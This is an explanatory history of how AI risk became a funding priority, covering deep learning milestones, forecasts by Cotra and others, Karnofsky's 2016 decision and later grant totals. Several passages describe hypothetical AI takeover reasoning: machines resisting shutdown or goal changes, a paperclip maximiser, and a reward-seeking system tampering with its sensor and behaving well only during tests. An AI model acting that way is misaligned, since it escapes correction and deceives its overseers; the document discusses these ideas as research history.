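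Even the comparison with nuclear war could be wrong if people make mistakes about AI that they don't make about other dangers. The benchmark results revealed one such mistake, which would make the estimates for AI too low. The sceptics suspected an opposite mistake, that people give too much weight to a detailed story about a machine nobody has built. If both groups made the same mistake, comparing their estimates would not reveal it.

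## Deep learning results and researchers' accounts of changing their minds

Some researchers cite the main deep learning results when they explain why they changed their minds about AI. Their accounts support the simple explanation that the field turned to AI because AI began to work much better than people had expected. Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Yudkowsky founded an organisation devoted to AI twelve years before the first of these results. When Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for Open Philanthropy, moved her central date ten years earlier in 2022, she put surprising results near the bottom of her list of reasons.

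### Five results, 2012 to 2023

All five results came from deep learning, in which a large network of simple connected units learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The idea was decades old, but computers only became fast enough for large networks around 2012 (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023).

AlexNet, a neural network that named the objects in photographs, won the ImageNet contest in 2012. In that contest, a program gets a picture wrong if the right label is not among its five best guesses. According to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the best error rate fell by 9.4 percentage points that year, compared with a usual drop of about 3 points a year. By 2015 the best error rate was 3.6%, lower than a trained human's 5.1%.

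The Atari-playing program came from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought for $500 million. DeepMind published a first version in 2013. By 2015 a single design could play many of the games about as well as a person, which was surprising because nobody had adjusted it for each game.

AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four of five games in March 2016. Only a few years earlier, some people had expected such a win to take at least another decade. Karnofsky thought it was debatable whether the result should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware had gone into it.

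OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a language model, a network trained to predict the next word in a text. Earlier language models did the one task they were built for, but GPT-3 could attempt a new one, such as translation, after seeing a couple of examples. The same year, OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", which showed that a model's prediction errors fell predictably as its size, training data and computing power grew. Developers could now estimate, before training a larger model, how much better its predictions would be.

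GPT-4 (2023) used the same approach. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton thought the model was starting to show common sense. Researchers who thought human-level AI was far away had often cited AI's lack of common sense as a reason.

These results bear on how many separate inventions human-level AI would need. Karnofsky described two possibilities. Each kind of intellectual work might need its own specialised method, and progress would be slow, or a few general methods might handle most of the work. He thought the older history of AI fitted the first better, and that deep learning was evidence for the second. Some of the progress, though, came from spending more on computers. The computing power used to train leading systems had doubled about every two years until 2010, and a chart that Burden and colleagues reproduce shows it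 doubling every 5.7 months from then until about 2015.

### Arguments that needed no results

Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a safe superintelligence. He relied on the mathematician I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that, because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Yudkowsky expected that the first AI that improved itself in this way would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

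Bostrom and others worked out why such a machine might be dangerous. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very clever machine could have a pointless goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering.

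Limiting the goal doesn't obviously help. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips and then stop can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it could keep gathering resources to count them again. An off switch raises a similar problem, because an AI designed to value shutdown too little has a reason to prevent it, and one designed to value it too much has a reason to make people press the switch.

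No AI system of the 2000s could confirm or refute this reasoning, because it concerned machines far beyond any that existed. Martin Rees compared belief in an approaching "singularity" of runaway progress to belief in the Rapture. The arguments also assume that the AI consistently acts to maximise some measure of success. Burden and colleagues point out that humans don't do this, so general intelligence does not require it, and nobody knows whether advanced AI would.

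Bostrom brought these ideas together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its central arguments are about what a superintelligent machine would do however people built it, so they don't depend on the success of neural networks. Bostrom had made an early version of the argument in 2002. Deep learning could still have influenced the book, which appeared two years after AlexNet.

The book reached a much larger audience than the field's earlier work, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Burden and colleagues say the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. The timing is consistent with this, but the book, the finished Atari player and AlphaGo all appeared within about two years, so dates alone cannot separate their effects.

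### Yudkowsky on AlphaGo and the missing fire alarm

AlphaGo changed Yudkowsky's view of how difficult it would be to build powerful AI, but not his choice of subject, since he had already been working on AI risk for well over a decade. He compared AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's methods were hard to apply to anything else, so its victory mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. AlphaGo's methods were more general. Yudkowsky concluded in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that existing techniques would probably go further than expected, and that human learning was easier to match than he had believed.

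Yudkowsky's main argument in the essay was that people should not wait for a decisive result. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did so when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no AI result to have the same effect, since experts could always dispute what it meant.

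Yudkowsky also thought that experts would be poor at seeing the technology coming. He cited Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew with his brother two years later, and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These examples show that confident denials can be wrong, but Yudkowsky selected them for that reason, and he acknowledged that many people who said "fifty years" were right.

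The AI researcher Oren Etzioni took the opposite view, that certain achievements would serve as "canaries" and give ample warning. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that human-level AI might arrive soon after those achievements.

The events of 2023 partly supported both men. More than 27,000 people signed an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, which was closer to a general alarm than Yudkowsky had expected. But experts still disagreed about what the new systems meant, as he had predicted. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, but AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that neither quite agreed with him.

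### Cotra's forecasts of 2020 and 2022

Cotra published numbers both before and after she changed her mind, which makes her account easier to check than most. In 2020 she estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. As she explained on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she used this date as a stand-in for the date when such AI would arrive, though it could come sooner or later. She based the amount of computation needed largely on estimates of how much the human brain performs. The AI becomes affordable in the first year when:

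spending on one training run × computation per dollar × improvement in algorithms since 2020 ≥ computation needed with 2020 algorithms

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, revised the result:

| | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 15% chance of transformative AI | 2036 | 2030 |
| Year with an even chance | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
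| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Moving from a 15% chance to a 35% chance raised her odds from 15 to 85 to 35 to 65, or about threefold. She calculated that everything she had seen and thought about since 2020 therefore had to be about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

Cotra listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance. The most important was that she now thought a less capable AI would be enough. She had imagined one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would suffice, because the automated researchers could quickly build the rest. If they worked ten times as fast as people, ten years of research would take one. Such an AI would also have less need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, so it should be cheaper to train.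 Her next reasons were that enlarging language models to roughly the size of a brain might be enough, and that commercial success would probably attract more investment.

Her fifth and sixth reasons concerned actual results. Deep learning had not "hit a wall", which made her modestly more confident, and AI had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters predicted, though she was unsure how much weight to give this. Her last reason was a mistake in the original model, which had underestimated computation per dollar by a factor of nearly ten. At the rate she assumed, hardware would take about eight years to improve that much.

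One result pointed the other way. A 2022 study found that a model ten times larger would need ten times as much training data, rather than the roughly six times she had assumed, so training a very large model would cost more.

Five of Cotra's seven reasons came from rethinking or correcting her model, and she credited colleagues with several of the ideas. Progress may still have influenced her indirectly, because the idea of automating AI research with a larger language model is easier to take seriously after seeing GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-3 a month before she finished most of the 2020 work, so her first forecast may already have included some of its effect.

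The revision had little direct effect on funding. Cotra wrote that earlier dates should in theory lead Open Philanthropy to spend more on AI relative to biological risk. But it had already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the staff to find and assess grants.

### Hinton and others after language models

Hinton is the clearest case of someone who says that a result changed his mind. After he left Google in May 2023, Fortune (2023) cited recent interviews in which he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, he explained the change by pointing to Google's language model PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better than the networks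 he was building. He said he had "always kind of ignored" the danger that AI might wipe out humanity, but now thought there was a significant chance of it.

Besides pointing to PaLM, he argued that digital networks can share knowledge in a way that brains cannot, because whatever one copy learns, the others can have at once. That had been true throughout his career, but language models seem to have convinced him that the advantage mattered. Brown reports him saying that the models knew a thousand times as much as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain has.

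He thought such machines were dangerous because he expected an AI to discover that gaining control helps it achieve its other goals, which is essentially Omohundro's and Bostrom's earlier argument. The new results persuaded him that very intelligent machines might arrive soon, "maybe twenty years, maybe five".

Other people describe smaller changes. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay had long treated a computer win at Go as a sign that human-level AI was close, and became "far more worried" when AlphaGo won. The essay itself raised another reader's estimate of the chance of early human-level AI "from very low to plausible". In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster wrote that using ChatGPT and other language models had removed a doubt about what such models could understand. The forecaster blamed "my own prior state of ignorance" for that doubt and did not think the newest model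 had major new abilities.

### Founders and later entrants

The main dates fall in this order:

| Date | Result | Statement or decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute |
| 2002 | | Bostrom ranks superintelligence fourth among extinction risks |
| 2012 | AlexNet | |
| 2014 | | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2013–2015 | Atari player | |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
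| May 2016 | | Open Philanthropy says it plans to make AI a major priority |
| October 2017 | | Yudkowsky publishes his "fire alarm" essay |
| 2020 | GPT-3 and the scaling laws | Cotra's central date is 2050 |
| August 2022 | | Cotra's central date is 2040 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2023 | | Hinton leaves Google and warns of extinction |

Deep learning's success helps explain why others joined the founders, but not why the founders chose AI, since they did so before deep learning worked. For someone who had dismissed the argument about superintelligence as centuries too early, AlphaGo or GPT-4 removed the main objection. The founders already had organisations, a vocabulary and a popular book ready for the newcomers. Without these, the same results might have led people to worry mostly about jobs, surveillance or autonomous weapons.

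None of the three best-documented accounts comes from someone who switched to AI from work on another existential risk. Yudkowsky and Cotra were already working on AI, and Hinton had spent his career building it. Their accounts help explain why AI came to seem urgent, but they are weaker evidence of why people and money moved away from pandemics or nuclear war. Hinton's warning also came seven years after Open Philanthropy's decision.

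### How far to trust these accounts

People usually explain a change of mind afterward, when they know which results turned out to matter. They may name AlphaGo because it was memorable, even if a conversation with a friend had more effect. Their surprise is also hard to check, because few wrote down their expectations beforehand. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. One said programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of whether a computer can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores had been 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%.

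Forecasts are better evidence of surprise. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on several benchmarks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI experts' predictions for 32 milestones with what later happened, though its author found it hard to say exactly when AI had reached some of them. Such records can show that progress was faster than people expected, but not that it made anyone change jobs or priorities.

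The accounts also come mostly from people who stayed with AI. Someone who found GPT-3 unimpressive and carried on working on pandemics had little reason to write an essay about it. Cotra was unusually open about the pressures on her. Most of her social circle already believed transformative AI would come early, which helped to justify their careers, and people constantly told her that her dates were too late. She also felt pressure not to change her forecast much, because a large revision would make the original look unreasonable.

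### Progress up to 2026

By 2026, the doubters who expected deep learning to stall soon after GPT-3 had been proven wrong. Cotra's forecast was closer, but also wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that most of the assumptions her critics had challenged in 2020 had held up, but that her original date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

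The newest results have moved people's forecasts in different directions. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) halved its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate its own research within three years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier. Hinton said in April 2025 that AI had developed "even faster than I thought", and PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* (2025) gives his new range as 4 to 19 years. Counted from 2025, that range covers almost the same calendar years as his May 2023 estimate of "maybe twenty years, maybe five".

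Fast progress is stronger evidence for the founders' views on timing than for their views on danger. It suggests that machines more intelligent than people are closer, but it does not show that such machines would seek power. Progress also came somewhat differently than the founders expected. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI rapidly rewriting its own program, but most gains up to GPT-4 came from people training larger networks on more data.

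## Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to prioritise AI

In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Open Philanthropy announced that it would make AI a major priority. Its main funders were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. He had once advised donors not to give to the best-known organisation working on AI risk, and he published his reasons for that view and, later, for changing his mind.

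In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy chose to rely heavily on the judgement of individual leaders, including him, when selecting causes and grants. He called his move from sceptic to advocate a major factor in its decision to work on AI.

### The criticism of 2012

Karnofsky first heard the argument that AI could be dangerous in 2007, from people who later joined the effective altruism movement. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

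Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make a superintelligent machine safe by giving it the right goals. Even if the Institute built such a machine, had an apparently airtight argument that its goals were friendly, and asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument, he thought the chance of disaster would be above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that by the Institute's own reasoning even a small mistake would be fatal.

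Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". A tool works out the best answer and shows it to the user, who can ignore it. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but leaves the driving to the driver. An "agent" does the same calculation but then acts on the answer. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected very advanced AI to work that way too. People could then use it to study the safety problem before anyone built an agent. He argued that by concentrating on agents, the Institute might be making a disaster more likely.

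Some people replied that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would not apply a theory of friendly AI either, and that security measures were the remedy. This was a fair objection to the Institute's research, but in making it Karnofsky conceded that a safer design would not help if people chose not to use it.

Karnofsky also considered the Institute badly run. He concluded that withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, generally agreed that the complaints were correct or that the Institute had not answered them clearly in writing. Karnofsky still called the reduction of existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy".

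### The rankings of 2014 and 2015

Open Philanthropy compared many catastrophic risks before choosing AI. Its first ranking put AI third, behind biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight).

| Date | Biosecurity | AI | Other catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First | Third, though staff disagreed | Geoengineering second |
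| March 2015 | Top priority, with a full-time specialist to be hired | Second tier | Geoengineering and solar storms also in the second tier |
| April 2016 | At least $10 million in grants planned for the year | Major priority, with no spending target | One-off grants only |

Berger (2014) explained the first ranking in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. He thought natural hazards were less dangerous than human-made ones. Nuclear war missed the shortlist because American foundations already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear weapons, though he did not consider them less dangerous than his three leading candidates. The foundations spent hundreds of millions on climate change, and he knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions.

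Berger was inclined to trust most AI researchers, who seemed unworried about powerful autonomous machines. He guessed that AI would receive less money than biosecurity or geoengineering even if Open Philanthropy took it up. Karnofsky added a note to the same post saying that he considered AI substantially more promising. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify the work even with a fairly low chance of success.

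In March 2015 Open Philanthropy described biosecurity as the most threatening risk on its list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". It ranked biosecurity higher partly because a specialist would have plenty of possible grants to examine, while few people worked on AI risk. Elon Musk had also just promised $10 million for AI safety research, and nobody knew what gaps it would leave.

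### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of view at greater length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any subject so important would have experts, and that if hardly any of them supported the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He gave up this view in stages.

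After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He learned that many of their colleagues were uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, but did not necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing it.

Karnofsky wrote that the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 was the "most dramatic update" to his views. He had skimmed the book before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because he thought its message was much the same as the Institute's. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools and agents, which made him doubt that the argument explained their lack of interest.

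The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Open Philanthropy sent two people and paused its own investigation to wait for the result. Afterwards, many AI researchers signed an open letter supporting research to keep AI safe and beneficial. The letter and reports from the conference convinced Karnofsky that there was no strong, unpublished case against Bostrom's arguments, though he did not take the letter as an endorsement of them. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly given the problem more thought than Bostrom and the Institute's staff.

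Karnofsky had good reason to drop his old assumption, because experts' silence is weak evidence against an argument they have never considered. But finding no good rebuttal does not show that the argument is right, particularly when few qualified people have tried to write one.

His colleagues' reading of the open letter shows how hard it had become for experts' views to count against the cause. Coefficient Giving's August 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that the signatories might not have meant to support research on losing control of AI. If they did, the review treated their support as a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they didn't, signing without a public disclaimer suggested that they had not thought about the question, which the review also considered a reason for concern.

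Deep learning played a smaller part in Karnofsky's account. It made him think agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how an AI reached its answers. He had also become more confident in effective altruists and in long-term projects that produce no quick feedback. He read about the history of science and philanthropy and found more cases than he expected of people achieving a great deal mainly by reasoning. In 2015 he also came to expect powerful AI sooner.

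### The 10% estimate

The case for prioritising AI began with Karnofsky's estimate that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. One of his tests for transformative AI was whether it could do the work that earned more than half of the world's wages, at a similar cost to human workers.

Karnofsky gave surveys only limited weight. In the survey he considered most useful, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2024 machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person. He thought people had answered such questions off the cuff, and that those who chose to answer might be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

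He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other researchers listed kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet do. The list was not obviously very long, and no problem on it obviously needed decades of experiments. Their combined opinions implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

Karnofsky had once rejected arguments that asked donors to act on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He said AI was different because he had investigated the probability and could have reached a lower figure. For example, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. But he admitted that his AI estimate depended on many undocumented conversations, and he did not expect it to convince outsiders.

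Cotra's later forecasts for 2036, the end of the 20-year period, are consistent with the estimate of "at least 10%", but they are not an independent check because she worked for Karnofsky's organisation.

### From a 10% chance to a top priority

In his May 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same main title as the earlier review, Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. He worried mainly that governments or terrorists might use powerful AI to do almost unlimited damage, or that an AI might cause a catastrophe by accident while pursuing badly specified goals. He thought such an accident did not have "a high overall likelihood", because he expected people to take precautions, but he added that the danger could still be very important given how much was at stake.

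He then compared AI with Open Philanthropy's work on American policy. The best policy changes it had considered might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He argued that a change as large as the industrial revolution would matter so much more that AI would still rank higher after a discount for the 10% chance.

The comparison depends on more than that discount. A rough formula for the benefit of safety work is:

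expected lives saved = chance of transformative AI within 20 years × chance that it then kills everyone × share of that danger the work removes × number of people alive

Karnofsky gave a figure only for the first factor. If, for illustration, the second is 1% and the third, the share of the danger that the work removes, is 0.1%, then with 7 billion people alive the work saves 7,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $100 million, that is about $14,300 per life, less than half Newberry's estimate for asteroid detection. If the work removes only 0.001% of the danger, the cost rises to $1.4 million per life.

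A critic can therefore accept the 10% estimate and still reject the conclusion, by arguing either that people would almost certainly prevent a catastrophe without Open Philanthropy's help or that research in 2016 would make almost no difference. Rejecting only the 10% estimate weakens the case less. Karnofsky wrote that he would have kept AI as a focus area, though with a lower priority, even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible.

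Someone could also object to expected-value reasoning itself and refuse to spend money on a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster. The three chances in the example multiply to one in a million. Karnofsky defended the 10% as too large to count as a tiny probability, but that defence does not cover the product of all three.

The comparison with American policy also can't show that AI deserved more attention than pandemics, which could kill enormous numbers of people too. Karnofsky thought few other transformative events were much more likely than AI within 20 years, and he named pandemics as the main exception. He put AI first for other reasons. He thought AI had a wider gap between its best and worst outcomes, and that fast progress in it could speed up other dangerous technologies, including atomically precise manufacturing. He also thought it especially needed philanthropic money.

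### Neglect and tractability

Few funders supported work on AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year, and Musk's $10 million was spread over three years, making a total of a little over $5 million a year. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. An extra $1 million would have increased annual funding for AI risk by nearly 20%, but US biosecurity spending by only 0.02%.

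That calculation favours AI partly because it includes government money. Foundations gave very little to biosecurity, and Berger had pointed out that a small grant there might influence how the government spent its billions. Karnofsky admitted that the case that AI was neglected left "plenty of room for doubt". Musk and others had promised $1 billion to OpenAI, then a new non-profit, and well-funded laboratories might do all the useful safety research.

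His biggest doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. He had thought AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. The 10% estimate weakened this objection, since an AI built within 20 years might use methods researchers already knew.

Karnofsky had also learned of specific problems to work on. One involved systems that learn by maximising a reward, such as the score in a video game. A sufficiently capable system might find that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the score, and then prevent people from repairing the sensor. The system might behave well in tests and try this only after its release. Researchers could look for better designs before such a system existed. Karnofsky thought that even if their first results proved useless, grants would train people who could help later.

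He tested these views on AI researchers and made an effort to find sceptics. He and his colleagues approached 35 people, 25 of whom had spoken to them by May 2016. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most people seemed broadly supportive. But most had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk.

### A bet of staff time

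Karnofsky called the decision a larger "bet" than Open Philanthropy was making on any other cause that year in terms of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, though not necessarily in terms of money. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky (2016) set targets of at least $10 million each for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but none for AI, because he saw few grants that were ready to make.

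Daniel Dewey, an AI specialist, would work on the cause full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would give it much of their time. Karnofsky expected "major opportunity costs", since he and Beckstead would have less time to compare causes. This made it harder for Open Philanthropy to discover that some other risk deserved the money more. Open Philanthropy kept biosecurity as a priority, and it got its own full-time specialist that year, but geoengineering and solar storms were no longer priorities.

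### The first grants and the personal ties

Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in 2015, before it declared AI a major priority. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives the amount as $1,186,000. The grant added to Musk's funding for a research grant competition, which had drawn about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total.

Open Philanthropy's largest early AI grant was $5.5 million in 2016 to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a repost of a press report, put Open Philanthropy's total AI giving to that point at about $7.5 million. Nearly three-quarters of it had gone to Russell's centre. Russell's support for Bostrom's argument had also helped change Karnofsky's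 mind, though few other AI researchers of his standing worked on the problem.

Karnofsky disclosed personal ties to people behind the decision. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, whose views were central to the 10% estimate, were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Karnofsky shared a house with Beckstead, who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute. Dewey had worked at that institute and at the Future of Life Institute, which received the first grant. He had also been a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked on the grant competition that Open Philanthropy helped fund.

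Karnofsky thought these connections made Open Philanthropy unusually well placed to work on AI, but he also worried about an "echo chamber". He described his changing social circle as a relatively minor influence, which outsiders cannot check. The connections matter most for the 10% estimate, because readers could not examine the conversations behind it. They are less of a concern for the 2015 competition, where a panel of experts chose the projects. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own non-technical staff had chosen the winners.

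He promised to review progress and the use of senior staff time in about a year. Coefficient Giving dates the next annual review, *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, to 14 March 2017, ten months after the announcement. AI remained a priority after that review, though the staff shortage that Cotra described still limited AI grants in 2022.

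## Where the grant money went

Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016 but set no spending target for it. In the first half of 2022, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder, together still gave similar amounts to AI and biosecurity. By 2024 Open Philanthropy was committing more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity. It expects its AI commitments in 2026 to be about six times those of 2024. Other catastrophic risks have received far less than AI or biosecurity.

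### How analysts sorted the grants

Each funder publishes its own grants under its own headings. There is no single account of the field's money, though a few volunteers have combined the funders' lists.

In *Historical EA funding data* (2022), Tyler Maule found that effective altruist funders had made $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. Open Philanthropy labelled its grants with 25 focus areas, which Maule assigned to broader causes using his own judgement. He put all catastrophic risks into one category, so his main totals do not show how much money went to each risk.

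For *Historical EA funding data: 2025 update*, Jacco Rubens (2025) compiled the figures afresh from the funders' databases and converted them to 2025 dollars. His main charts also combine the catastrophic risks, but he later split Open Philanthropy's grants by risk, using Open Philanthropy's own labels.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which Stephen McAleese updated in January 2025, covers only funding for research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, not work on privacy, fairness or jobs. By his count, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, or 12% of its total giving across all causes.

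The funders' labels can mislead. One reader of Maule's post added up Open Philanthropy's grants from early 2022 and found only $1.8 million for AI. Maule explained that the AI label falls under a broader "longtermism" label, and that the downloadable file shows only one label per grant. One grant of more than $13 million had both labels, but the file listed it only as longtermism. Counting that grant as AI raises the total about eightfold.

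The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34 million in grants to 89 organisations in 2025. One analyst read all their websites and assigned each organisation one or two subjects. The lower estimate of a subject's funding counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on it, and the upper estimate also counts all the money for organisations that have it as one of their two subjects. Taking the midpoints, about 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Other catastrophic risks received about $161,000, or 0.5%.

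The analyst considered only what each organisation had done in the past two years, because many had recently moved to AI. An organisation that used to study nuclear war could therefore count as an AI organisation in 2025.

### Grants by danger

The table combines the figures that separate AI from other work. The 2022 figures come from readers' sums beneath Maule's post, and the 2023 figures come from McAleese. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its figures from 2024 onwards come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A dash means the source gives no figure.

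| Period | Funder | AI | Biosecurity | Other work in the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $15–25 million | $14 million | $3–13 million |
| February–June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $20 million | $30 million | $47 million |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $46 million | – | – |
| 2023 | SFF | $30 million | – | – |
| 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | – | $2.4 million, including any biosecurity |
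| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $168 million | $30 million | – |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $65 million | – |
| 2025 | SFF | $29 million | $2.6 million | $2.3 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected for the year | Over $150 million by about September | – |

Open Philanthropy's 2022 figure is a range because its labels don't fully separate AI grants from others. The lower figure adds the $13 million grant to those labelled AI. The upper figure counts everything under the longtermism label as AI except $3 million for short educational videos.

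In the 2022 figures, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund together gave about $44 million to biosecurity and between $35 million and $45 million to AI, so AI had no clear lead. In most years, however, AI had received the most money from Open Philanthropy's own grants for catastrophic risks, followed by biosecurity, according to Nuno Sempere's *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (2022).

The FTX Future Fund narrowed the gap. It began in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed in November, when FTX went bankrupt. Besides biosecurity and AI, it supported economic growth, research institutions, talented individuals and relations between the great powers. McAleese estimates that its AI grants had reached $32 million by August, though some grantees may never have received the money or may have had to return it. FTX staff also led a $580 million investment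 round in Anthropic, an AI company. Grant totals exclude this investment.

By 2024, AI was receiving 85% of the money that Open Philanthropy committed to AI and biosecurity together. In 2025 it received 84%, close to the SFF's 86%. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, also shifted toward AI. McAleese estimates that about half of its grants since 2017 went to AI, rising to about two-thirds in 2023.

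Much of the apparent rise in Open Philanthropy's AI spending, from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024, comes from differing definitions. The 2024 figure covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and recruitment. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The clearest jump in the records therefore came in 2025, nine years after the decision to prioritise AI.

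Open Philanthropy admitted that it had spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024. It had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and had been disappointed by the results of earlier technical grants. It also thought it had been slow to notice that better AI systems were making safety research more productive.

### Gaps in the records

Some grants never appear in a public database. Coefficient Giving usually publishes its grants within a few months, but it withholds a few because publicity could endanger the recipients or make their work less effective. Its database has also generally left out grants it advises for donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. These other donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025.

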